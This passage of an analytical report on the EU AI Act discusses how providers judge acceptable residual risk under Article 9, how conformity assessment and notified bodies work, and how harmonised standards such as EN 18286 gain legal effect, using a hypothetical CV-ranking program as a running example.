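| ALARP with k = 3 | Yes, because €1.2 million is below 3 × €500,000 |
| ALARP with k = 2 | No, because €1.2 million is above 2 × €500,000 |
| Cost-benefit | No, because €1.2 million is above €500,000 |

Which row applies determines whether about 100 people a year get a fair hearing. Risk-utility also weighs the remaining harm against the program's benefits. If the firm stops after the human check, €1 million of harm remains. That looks tolerable if the program saves employers €10 million in recruiters' time. If it saves them only €600,000, the program fails the test even though the firm has bought every measure that pays for itself. The comparison also doesn't show that employers get the savings while applicants bear the losses.

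### The dispute over costs and benefits

The argument for a plain cost-benefit test, which comes from the economics of accident law, is that a provider should spend on precautions until the next euro would prevent less than a euro of harm. Spending more than that wastes money and may keep useful systems off the market, contrary to the Act's stated aim of supporting innovation. If a safeguard makes the system less accurate, the lost usefulness counts as part of the safeguard's cost. Some who favour this approach would add a risk-utility test as a second step, so that a diagnostic tool could carry more residual risk than a program that decides staff bonuses.

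Supporters of this reading rely on the deletion of "as far as possible" from the text. That deletion doesn't seem enough to support the reading, given the wording that replaced the phrase and the fact that Parliament's express reference to benefits was also removed.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want costs made explicit, but they would not weigh them equally with risks. They start from the four factors that common-law courts use in negligence: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what precautions cost, and how much precautions would interfere with a useful activity. Courts rarely calculate the balance and mostly look for an obvious disproportion in either direction. For AI, Fraser and Bello y Villarino would resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution, and they suggest ALARP as a compromise because it suits a field with many improbable but grave harms.

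They take seriously the objection that a company's engineers are the wrong people to make such judgements, since the company saves money whenever it resolves a doubt in its own favour. They propose involving regulators and the people affected, but Article 9 as enacted doesn't require a provider to consult any of the people its program will rank.

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an article in the repository of the London School of Economics, argues that the enacted text already contains the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. It places high-risk systems in a middle band between intolerable and negligible risk, where they are allowed only if their providers keep reducing the risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. It also argues that the acceptable level of risk falls over time, because a bias that can't be removed now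 may be removable in a few years. The remaining harm must pass a legal test as well as a numerical one, so a bias that amounts to systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable.

Some guides to this debate could leave the impression that Ebers opposes weighing benefits.

*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), written with the support of the technology industry association CCIA Europe, faults the Act for considering only the dangers of a system. Ebers gives the example of a diagnostic model that is more accurate than its rivals but opaque. The medical device rules let a manufacturer argue that the accuracy outweighs the opacity, and he finds it unclear whether the AI Act does too.

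Ebers's second complaint is in tension with his first. He argues that fundamental rights are binary, in that an act is either lawful or not, and that a method built on averages can dismiss even immense harm to one person. The 200 wrongful rejections that remain after the human check might fall on applicants at random, or they might all fall on blind applicants whose software produces unusual layouts. The expected harm is €1 million either way, but the second pattern may be unlawful discrimination. If rights can't be traded off by degrees, it is hard to see how the program's benefits could justify the second pattern.

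The Act's wording fits ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") better than it fits a simple cost-benefit test or an unlimited duty to reduce risk. "Technically feasible" implies that a firm can't stop reducing risk as soon as the costs exceed the benefits, while "reasonably" and "appropriate" imply that the duty has some limit. However, the Act contains no phrase like "grossly disproportionate", and a court could interpret it differently.

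*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) proposes three conditions for accepting residual risk that don't depend on choosing a formula. The responsible people must have reduced the risk as far as reasonably possible, be able to publicly justify tolerating the rest, and keep the assessment open to revision. Article 9 has something close to the first and third conditions, but it does not oblige the firm to justify its decision in public.

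### When the probability is unknown

The calculation above assumed that the firm knew its error rate. Suppose instead that it knows only that the rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, perhaps because unusual layouts hardly appear in its data. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no levels, so the firm chooses its own limit of 500 wrongful rejections a year.

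| True error rate | Rejections without the check | Rejections with the check | Harm prevented by the check | Does the check repay its €2 million? | Within the limit after the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 | €40,000 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | €4 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 | €40 million | Yes | No |

The check costs fifty times what it saves at the lowest error rate in the range and saves twenty times what it costs at the highest, where the program is still unacceptable. The check saves more than it costs once the error rate exceeds 1 in 2,000, and the program breaches the limit even with the check once the rate exceeds 1 in 400. Both thresholds are well inside the range, so the firm can't tell from its information whether the check is worth its cost or whether the program would be acceptable with it.

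If a firm picks a value in the middle of the range, the result depends on which average it uses. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 1 in 200, which gives roughly 5,000 wrongful rejections a year, or 1,000 with the check, so the program is unacceptable. The geometric mean, a common choice when a range spans several powers of ten, is about 1 in 3,200, which gives some 316 rejections and is within the limit even without the check. The check would then cost €2 million and prevent only about €1.3 million of harm, so the firm would not have to buy it under a cost-benefit test.

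Both averages are defensible, and the firm learns nothing about its program by choosing one. Yet the choice can change the program's rating from unacceptable to acceptable, so that it needs no safeguard. Gasiola and colleagues warn of this kind of "risk hacking".

ALARP works somewhat better. With k = 3, the check becomes compulsory at any error rate above 1 in 6,000, so the firm has to buy it under either average. But ALARP doesn't determine whether the program is acceptable with the check in place, and Article 9 doesn't specify which point in the range to use. A cautious firm would judge the program at the top of the range and hold it back until further measures or better data brought the worst case under the limit.

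### Harms that a costlier search might have found

The firm may also face a risk it doesn't know to look for. Suppose most hospitals in a region buy the program, and it undervalues a nursing diploma from a college that closed years ago. One hospital's data would show only a few odd rejections, but across the region several hundred nurses would be unable to find work. The firm could have discovered this before release by spending €2 million to link records from many hospitals.

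Whether a provider must search for hidden faults depends on the meaning of "reasonably foreseeable". On the economic reading, it must search, as with safeguards, when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a firm's engineers put the chance of finding a serious hidden fault at 1 in 100, and the fault would cause €100 million of harm that the firm could prevent entirely by finding it. The search is then worth €1 million, and the firm may reasonably skip it if it costs more. If the engineers instead put the chance at 1 in 20, the search is worth €5 million, and skipping it would be a breach if it costs less. The engineers have even less basis for this number than for an error rate, because they are estimating whether a fault nobody has seen exists. The calculation includes the severity of the harm, but a low enough estimate of the chance of finding a fault will justify skipping the search,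 however severe the harm.

If the firm may skip the search, it doesn't have to identify the fault, so under the rest of Article 9 it has no measure to adopt and no residual risk from the fault to judge. It can comply in full while the nurses lose their careers. Once complaints reach the firm, monitoring brings the fault within step (c), and the firm must then deal with it as a known risk, which protects later applicants.

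The wording also gives a provider some reason to search less thoroughly for risks. The Act's strictest phrase, "technically feasible", applies to risks the provider has already identified, whereas the search itself only has to be reasonable. The standard is presumably objective, so a firm can't avoid the duty by ignoring what a careful competitor would have noticed. But to prove a breach, an authority must show what the provider would have found in a search it never made.

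After a disaster, the opposite error may occur, because people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. A judge who has read about the unemployed nurses may find it hard to believe that nobody could have foreseen the harm. One proposed remedy borrows the business judgment rule from company law. The rule began in the United States, and under it courts don't second-guess a decision that managers made in good faith and on adequate information, even if it turned out badly. An authority applying the rule to Article 9 would ask whether the firm had enough information when it decided against the search, and whether it could explain why it relied on one measure of fairness and ignored others. The authority would not hold the outcome against the firm.

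This approach would be fairer to a firm that decided carefully and had bad luck. The analogy is strained, though, because the rule developed to protect managers who take risks with their own company's money, and the nurses never agreed to bear any risk for the firm. The approach also leaves the original problem in place, since somebody still has to decide how much information was enough.

A review of this kind would mostly examine records, and the Act requires many of them. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and had four AI specialists classify them. Most concern processes and documents, and only a minority directly address a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. The firm's file could therefore be complete, listing every risk the firm considered and every reason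 it gave for stopping, without mentioning the nursing diploma.

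## How a conformity assessment is carried out

The assessor works mainly from the provider's documentation, so a CV-ranking system could still pass if its file never mentions how it treats a nursing diploma. The type of system determines who assesses it. A firm that provides a CV-ranking system assesses it itself, while a company that sells facial recognition may have to pay an outside assessor, called a notified body. A maker of medical devices follows the procedure in medical device law, with the AI requirements added.

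### What the assessor examines

Every route covers the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 and the quality management system of Article 17, meaning the written procedures by which a provider designs, tests and monitors its products. Article 8 contains the general duty to comply. For the CV-ranking firm, the rest might look like this:

| Article | Requirement | What the firm might show |
|---|---|---|
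| 9 | Risk management | Hazards, measures, and reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| 10 | Data governance | Where the past applications came from and how the firm checked them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | The file itself |
| 12 | Automatic logs | A record of each ranking |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Instructions on which jobs the program suits |
| 14 | Human oversight | A screen on which a recruiter can overrule a score |
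| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Test results, and defences against CVs that contain hidden instructions |
| 17 | Quality management | Procedures for testing, handling data and dealing with complaints |

Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the file. In Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act, these include test logs, test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, the system's accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The provider chooses its own performance metrics and must explain why they are appropriate. If the firm measures how often its program agrees with recruiters' past decisions, it can truthfully report 95 percent agreement without finding out whether those recruiters chose well.

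The Digital Omnibus reduced the paperwork for smaller companies without changing the requirements, so assessors will have less to read. Small and medium-sized firms, and those that have just outgrown that category, may use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies have to accept. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system, which previously only microenterprises could do. The European Parliament and Council specify that this must not affect the level of protection.

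### Who must use which route

| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (recruitment, credit, policing, asylum and so on) | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| Other biometrics, for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | A market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
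| AI in Annex I, Section A products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product law specifies |
| A Section A product that also has an Annex III use | Whoever the product law specifies |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. With so few harmonised standards published, a biometrics provider that had to comply today would need a notified body. The CV-ranking firm has no choice either, since Article 43(2) requires self-assessment for recruitment. It could not get a notified body's certificate under the Act, even if it wanted one to reassure its customers.

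Whether a system needs an outside assessor doesn't depend on how much harm it could do. Providers do their own assessment before marketing software that helps the police evaluate evidence or officials examine an asylum claim, while an emotion-recognition system can need an outside assessor.

Some dangerous products do not appear in the table. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, compared the Act's routes with those in the product laws. All four work at Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors. The law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment. Their example is custom-made software that informs a diagnosis, where a wrong decision could kill the patient. Because the device needs no third-party assessment, none of the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to its AI. They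 think legislators probably didn't intend this and call for an urgent correction.

### Internal control

The self-assessment procedure is short enough to fit in four numbered points, as the unofficial online text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* shows. The provider makes three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements.
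3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the arrangements for monitoring after release, are consistent with the documentation.

At the CV-ranking firm, a compliance manager might read the company's procedures, check the file against the Act article by article, and then ask the engineers whether the model on sale is the version they tested. If the manager finds no discrepancies, the firm can declare conformity the same afternoon.

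Annex VI does not require new testing or an outside reviewer, and the person who built the system may also check it. The second check relies on the results of testing that the firm should have done earlier. The third can reveal that the file describes a better product than the one customers receive. But none of the three checks will catch a fault that is missing from the file and that nobody remembers.

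Jacobs and colleagues object mainly that the procedure happens only once. In their view, a single inspection cannot show whether a system conforms if it keeps learning, or if it is a "black box" whose behaviour its makers can't fully predict. They say the assessor also has to examine how the organisation handles surprises, and return later to check whether it does what it promised. Internal control includes an examination of the organisation but not this later check.

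### Assessment by a notified body

Annex VII describes the fuller procedure:

1. The provider applies to one notified body of its choice, declares in writing that it has not made the same application elsewhere, and sends its quality management documents and the technical file.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision.
3. It reads the technical file. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate by a remote connection.
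4. It may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. If all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, it may make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that training has set).
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.
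7. It audits the provider periodically, can visit the premises, and may run more tests during an audit. The provider must report any change that could affect compliance.

This procedure largely meets the criteria set out by Jacobs and colleagues, since it covers both the organisation and the system and continues after the sale. The certificate is officially called a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which is accurate because a notified body can issue one without operating the system if it finds the provider's tests convincing.

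The order of the steps saves money and protects trade secrets, but it works best for faults that somebody already suspects. Suppose a facial recognition system confuses people who wear a new style of glasses, and the test images predate that style. Examining the model might reveal the weakness, but the notified body would first have to explain why it needed the model, which it can't do if it suspects nothing. It is more likely to find the fault at the third step, where an experienced reader of the data may notice how old the images are.

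### The product route

Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer of a Section A product follows the assessment procedure in the law covering that product. Most of these laws use a common set of modules, lettered A to H. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own production. In module B, a notified body examines the product type, and another module, such as C, then covers whether the manufactured units match that type. Module H relies on a quality system that covers the whole process. The laws on medical devices have their own procedures.

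Lawmakers wrote most of these procedures without AI in mind, and Jacobs and colleagues found that they fit it badly. Under the original Article 43(3), a manufacturer using modules B and C could get an AI component approved without a quality management audit. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have added the audit but removed the notified body's powers over documents, data and models. As a result, an assessor using module H could have approved the organisation without looking at the AI.

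As adopted by the European Parliament and Council, Article 43(3) now requires an assessment of the quality management system, with the later audits, and retains the powers in steps 3 to 5 above. Jacobs and colleagues published a week before the final text appeared in the Official Journal, so their criticism on this point applies to the old Article and the proposal. The amendment does not resolve their more general concern that a procedure for finding defects in physical production may not detect a threat to fundamental rights, such as a system that grows more biased as people react to its output.

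A notified body doesn't always take part. A toy manufacturer, for instance, may assess its own product if it has applied the harmonised standards for toys. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to bring in an outside assessor. It is unclear who then assesses the quality management system, because Annex VII assigns that task to a notified body and the manufacturer may not have one. Presumably the manufacturer assesses its own system, but the Article doesn't settle this.

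The medical part of this route may shrink under a reform of the medical device rules now before the European Parliament. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such tests, but the warning may still be right.

### Declaration, marking and registration

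If a system passes, its provider signs an EU declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility". In the declaration, the provider identifies the system, states that it conforms, cites the standards used, and names the notified body if there was one. The provider then affixes the CE mark, in digital form for software, followed by the notified body's number if one took part. The provider keeps the declaration available to the authorities for ten years.

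The provider of an Annex III system must also register it in the EU database before release. The entry covers the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. It need not include test reports or the technical file, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to use the database to check the evidence behind the declaration. Providers register systems for policing, migration and border control in a non-public section of the database, and systems for critical infrastructure in national registers.

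A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products. The body can extend it after a reassessment, or suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. A self-assessed system has no certificate to expire, and its provider only has to keep the declaration up to date and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to let a specific system onto its national market before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, the police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and request permission during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results. The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the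 requirements, so it must reach the same conclusion as an assessor would, but faster and probably on less evidence. The Commission and the other member states have 15 days to object. For AI in Section A products, only the exceptions in the relevant product law apply.

### What a pass establishes

Three faults in the CV-ranking program show how much the answer depends on the state of knowledge. The last column is hypothetical because notified bodies do not assess recruitment systems.

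| Fault | What the firm knows | Internal control | A notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks down women who took parental leave | It has tested for this and recorded the result | The firm decides whether its own result is good enough | Can reject the firm's judgement |
| Misreads unusual layouts | It has named the problem but has little data on the rate | The firm may accept a wide range | Can demand more tests |
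| Undervalues a nursing diploma from a closed college | Nothing | Not in the file | Not in the file, but could turn up in the body's own tests |

In all three rows, a pass means that an assessor judged the documents, procedures and test results sufficient on a particular date. A pass is quite informative in the parental leave case, where the assessor can compare a measurement with a threshold. With the layouts, a pass under internal control may show only that the firm was comfortable with its uncertainty, and in the diploma case a pass gives the nurses no information.

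A program that passes can still do harm. The 200 qualified applicants it wrongly rejects each year, even after the human check, are part of a residual risk that somebody judged acceptable. The assessment also covers the program and its test data as of that date, but the next year's applicants may write their CVs differently.

Jacobs and colleagues warn providers against relying too heavily on the CE mark. It does not protect them against product liability, and a completed assessment often does not justify concluding that a system meets all mandatory safety requirements. A court could therefore find a product defective even if its provider had followed the procedure correctly.

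### How an organisation becomes a notified body

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to its country's notifying authority, which assesses and designates it, then monitors it. The preferred evidence of competence is accreditation, in which a national accreditation body confirms that the organisation meets the relevant standard for assessors. The notifying authority reports the designation to the Commission and the other member states, using the codes in the new Annex XIV.

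The list has 22 codes, and one organisation may need several. To assess a system that recognises faces in video, for example, it would presumably need the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. The categories are broad. A single technology code covers all generative AI, so holding it is weak evidence that an assessor has worked with a particular kind of model.

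To get more assessors, the European Parliament and Council made two concessions to bodies that already work under the product laws in Section A. Such a body may assess high-risk AI in those products without a new designation if its existing notification included a check of certain independence and competence requirements. It must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body with designations under several product laws needs to apply only once. Where the product law provides for it, a body can also seek designation under that law and the AI Act through a single application and a unified assessment.

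Recital 18 describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, half a year before manufacturers first have to comply. Article 43(3) itself sets only the deadline for applying. It does not specify what a body may do in August 2028 if the authority is still considering its application.

The Commission's role in assessing systems under the AI Office's supervision is also limited. It must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly. The Office's authority over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models does not extend to AI in Annex I products. Most Annex III uses don't need an outside assessor either, so these assessments mainly cover biometric systems.

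It is hard to say how many organisations have completed the whole process. According to DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026), the German testing company in March became the first certification body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation shows competence, but only designation by a notifying authority gives a body the power to carry out assessments. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* blurs this distinction by describing the accreditation as official authorisation. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that handle designation for medical AI. Qualified organisations in those countries may have nowhere to apply for designation.

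### Should providers assess themselves?

The shortage of assessors is probably the best argument for self-assessment. If every provider of recruitment, credit and education software needed a certificate by December 2027, a handful of notified bodies would face a long queue, which would delay useful products as well as bad ones. The legislators evidently considered this, because Article 43(6) lets the Commission move any of the self-assessed uses to the notified body route but requires it to consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

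Cost and speed also favor assessment by the provider itself. An outside assessor charges fees, which a small firm has to spread over fewer sales. Under Annex VII, the provider also has to tell the notified body about every change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. This would be slow for a firm that updates its program every month. The firm's own engineers know the program better than an outside assessor does and can check a change the same day.

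The provider's engineers know the system, but their employer loses money if they find a serious fault the week before a launch. Outside assessors also face commercial pressure, since the provider pays them, but they don't lose the sale if they find a fault. They also see the work of several companies. Someone who has examined ten hiring programs may know that foreign or discontinued diplomas cause problems, and ask about them.

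Defenders of self-assessment answer that the law punishes dishonesty. By signing the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance, and it can be fined for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information. How well this deters cheating depends on how likely the provider is to be caught. Suppose the CV-ranking firm skips a €2 million check it knows it needs and signs anyway. If getting caught would mean €10 million in fines and claims, cheating saves the firm money on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 5. It may well be, because rejected applicants rarely learn why a program ranked them low.

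Liability has even less effect on honest mistakes. A possible fine may make a firm search a little harder, but the firm can't report a fault it doesn't know about, such as the one with the nursing diploma. A notified body might not find that fault either. An outsider would help most with the unusual layouts, a harm that people can name but have barely measured. An assessor with no stake in the sale can refuse to accept the firm's preferred estimate of that harm.

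On balance, the shortage of assessors justifies starting with self-assessment, but not keeping it once more assessors are available. Article 43(6) allows for a change but sets no date for one, and the Commission must also consider how effective self-assessment under Annex VI has been at preventing or minimising risks. Evidence on this will be hard to collect, because a provider that fails its own check can repair or shelve the system, and Annex VI doesn't require it to tell anyone. A notified body that refuses a certificate, by contrast, must inform its notifying authority and the other notified bodies, so there is a record of the failure.

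## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A firm that assesses its own CV-ranking program needs a more definite benchmark than Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, the authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As of early December 2026, only one standard has this effect for the AI Act, and it covers how a provider organises its work.

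### How a standard acquires legal effect

A 2012 regulation on standardisation lays down the procedure, which is the same for AI as for lifts or toys:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more European standards bodies. It names the legal provisions that need standards and sets a deadline.
2. A technical committee writes the draft. For AI this is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies.
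3. The national bodies open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone interested may comment.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard reflects the law and fulfils the request.
6. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

The standard has no legal effect until the last step, as the European Commission confirmed in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. A provider that buys a finished standard and follows every clause before then still has no presumption of conformity.

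A harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act, and the presumption of conformity covers only the provisions matched there. Following a standard on logging gives a firm no presumption that its training data comply. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, call this mapping "a contract with the presumption of conformity" and warn that a vague mapping would weaken the presumption and make litigation more likely.

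### Who has to prove what

Providers may use their own methods instead of harmonised standards, but they must then defend those methods in detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the burden shifts to public authorities to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards.

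The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. Suppose the CV-ranking firm still has only a very wide range for its program's error rate, and an authority suspects that the true rate is near the top of that range, but neither can prove its case. Without a presumption of conformity, the firm loses because it has to demonstrate compliance and can't. If it had followed a referenced standard on accuracy, the burden would shift to the authority, which would lose even though nobody knew any more about the program.

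Challenging the presumption depends on someone having found a defect. An authority can rebut it for a particular system, for example by testing the system and showing that it marks down women even though the firm followed the standard. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object that the standard itself doesn't fully satisfy the law, and the Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the reference to the standard.

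Under Article 41, the Commission may write common specifications, which carry the same presumption, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It may do so only if no reference to a suitable standard exists or is likely to appear within a reasonable time. CEN and CENELEC had already missed two deadlines by February 2026, but the Commission was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to consider filling the gaps with guidance, which carries no presumption, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. But officials writing common specifications would face the same technical problems that have slowed the committee.

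### Deadlines and drafts

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act was signed, with a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025, a dozen or so Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request to fit the final text of the Act and moved the deadline to August. The European Parliament records that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

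In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote.

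So far only one standard, EN 18286, has completed the procedure. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, which Article 17 covers. The two bodies approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The European Parliament's timeline gives the publication date as October, when the Commission acted. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 put the reference in the Official Journal, and the standard became applicable on 14 October.

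The presumption now exists for EN 18286, although its legal basis is not entirely clear. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the Article 40 presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can give a presumption for Article 17 as well, since it has assessed an international standard for that purpose. A provider that relied on EN 18286 in a dispute might still have to argue that the presumption covers Article 17.

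The other main standards were still drafts in July 2026, when Luxembourg's standards authority listed them in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Draft |
|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 |
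| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy of computer vision systems | prEN 18281 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 |

The European Parliament's timeline lists all the remaining standards as still in development on 21 October. EN 18286 took about eleven months from the start of its enquiry to the publication of its reference. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by January 2027 to be usable when the duties for Annex III systems begin that December. A draft that entered in January would leave providers no time to apply the standard before the deadline.

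### Robustness of what, and to what?

In an earlier list from Portail Qualité, 18229-2 was a draft on accuracy and robustness. In the July list, 18229-2 covers transparency, and none of the European drafts listed has "robustness" in its title. The list covers only the major projects, so work on robustness may be continuing elsewhere. Still, the subject is a good example of why the committee is late.

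Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, start from a definition that most engineers would accept: a system is robust if its performance stays similar when its inputs change a little. As a formula:

P₀ − P(d) ≤ t, for every disturbance d in the set D

Here P₀ is the system's performance on ordinary inputs, P(d) is its performance under a disturbance d, and t is the largest loss the assessor will tolerate. Someone has to choose the performance measure, the set of disturbances D and the tolerance t before anyone can run a test. Tamponi and colleagues call the choice of performance measure "robustness of what" and the choice of disturbances "robustness to what". Article 15 specifies neither and gives no value for t.

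A general standard can't easily settle them either, as Tamponi and colleagues' comparison of two medical studies shows. Both studies used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in images. In one, researchers detecting kidney cancer in tissue slides were worried about deliberate manipulation, so they subjected the network to six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the other, researchers detecting signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays trained the network on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones to see whether it still worked on a different population. Each test suited its purpose, but neither would have revealed the weakness the other was designed to find.

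The CV-ranking firm has the same freedom. It could include only typing errors in D, measure a loss of one percentage point and truthfully report that its program is robust. If it also included unusual layouts, the loss might be ten points.

The only robustness document that the European bodies had adopted by November 2025 doesn't narrow this choice. It is a technical report surveying statistical, mathematical and experimental methods for neural networks only. The Commission has requested more, including concrete testing procedures and, where a standard can't cover every purpose, at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them. But the Commission's checklist for assessing finished standards also requires wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A range of tests meets that condition only if the standard also contains a rule for choosing among them, because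 otherwise a provider can choose a test that its system passes.

Tamponi and colleagues would add a second layer of standards. General standards would set out terms and principles, while standards for each field would list the disturbances relevant to it. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of current methods, to which providers could contribute. Bisconti and Galisai also favour layered standards, because an error rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Their profile for clinical systems, for example, would set a minimum sensitivity and require confidence scores to be reliable across demographic groups.

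This seems the right design, but it needs many more documents from a committee that hasn't finished the general ones. The repository would be easier to update than a standard because its contents would be advisory. But they would carry no presumption of conformity, so providers would have less reason to follow them.

### No trip switch for discrimination

A standard for electrical safety can set a limit because the harm can be measured physically. The residual-current devices that protect people in their homes usually cut the power when about 30 milliamps leak to earth, a level based on what current does to the human heart. Any competent laboratory can check whether a device trips in time.

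Discrimination has no equivalent. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through the CV-ranking program, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women meet the employer's criteria, perhaps because the job requires experience in a trade that few women used to enter. The program shortlists 90 percent of the qualified applicants of each sex, or 180 men and 90 women, and nobody else. Qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted, but among all applicants, women are half as likely as men to be shortlisted.

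This program would meet a standard that limited differences in error rates but would probably fail one that limited differences in selection rates. Under EU equality law, whether the program is lawful depends on whether the experience requirement serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A court decides that on the facts of each case, and it could reach opposite conclusions about two employers who use identical software.

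StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* shows that the draft on risk management nevertheless applies to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. For fundamental rights too, the draft lets the provider set the limit. If the Commission gives this draft a reference in its present form, a firm could decide for itself how much discrimination to tolerate and still obtain a presumption of conformity for its risk management. An authority that thought the firm tolerated too much would then have to prove a breach of the Act.

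A profile for recruitment could narrow the firm's choice by prescribing which groups to compare and which measures to report. That would make results comparable and expose the worst programs. A technical committee would still have to decide how large a difference is tolerable, which is a political judgement.

### A standard for the organisation

EN 18286 avoids most of these difficulties because it applies to the company. It covers how a provider in any sector defines, runs and maintains its quality management system. The word "quality" could mislead a buyer. It means compliance here, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft.

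Two firms could have identical procedures for testing, handling data and answering complaints, and an auditor could correctly confirm that both follow EN 18286. One firm's program might still treat the nursing diploma correctly while the other firm's program treats it incorrectly because its engineers happened to train it on older records. The audit wouldn't reveal this difference, because the auditor checked whether the procedures existed and whether people followed them.

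A performance standard would set a condition for the system itself, such as a maximum error rate on a specified set of CVs. The Commission's checklist favours this kind of standard, because it calls for requirements on a product's design and properties and advises against requirements on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits that criterion poorly because of the Act itself. Article 17 imposes a duty on the organisation, so a standard that supports it can hardly avoid setting requirements for the organisation.

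Many companies already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes both a discrimination lawsuit and a delayed product launch. The Act is concerned with harm to people, such as an applicant rejected because of discrimination, whether or not she sues.

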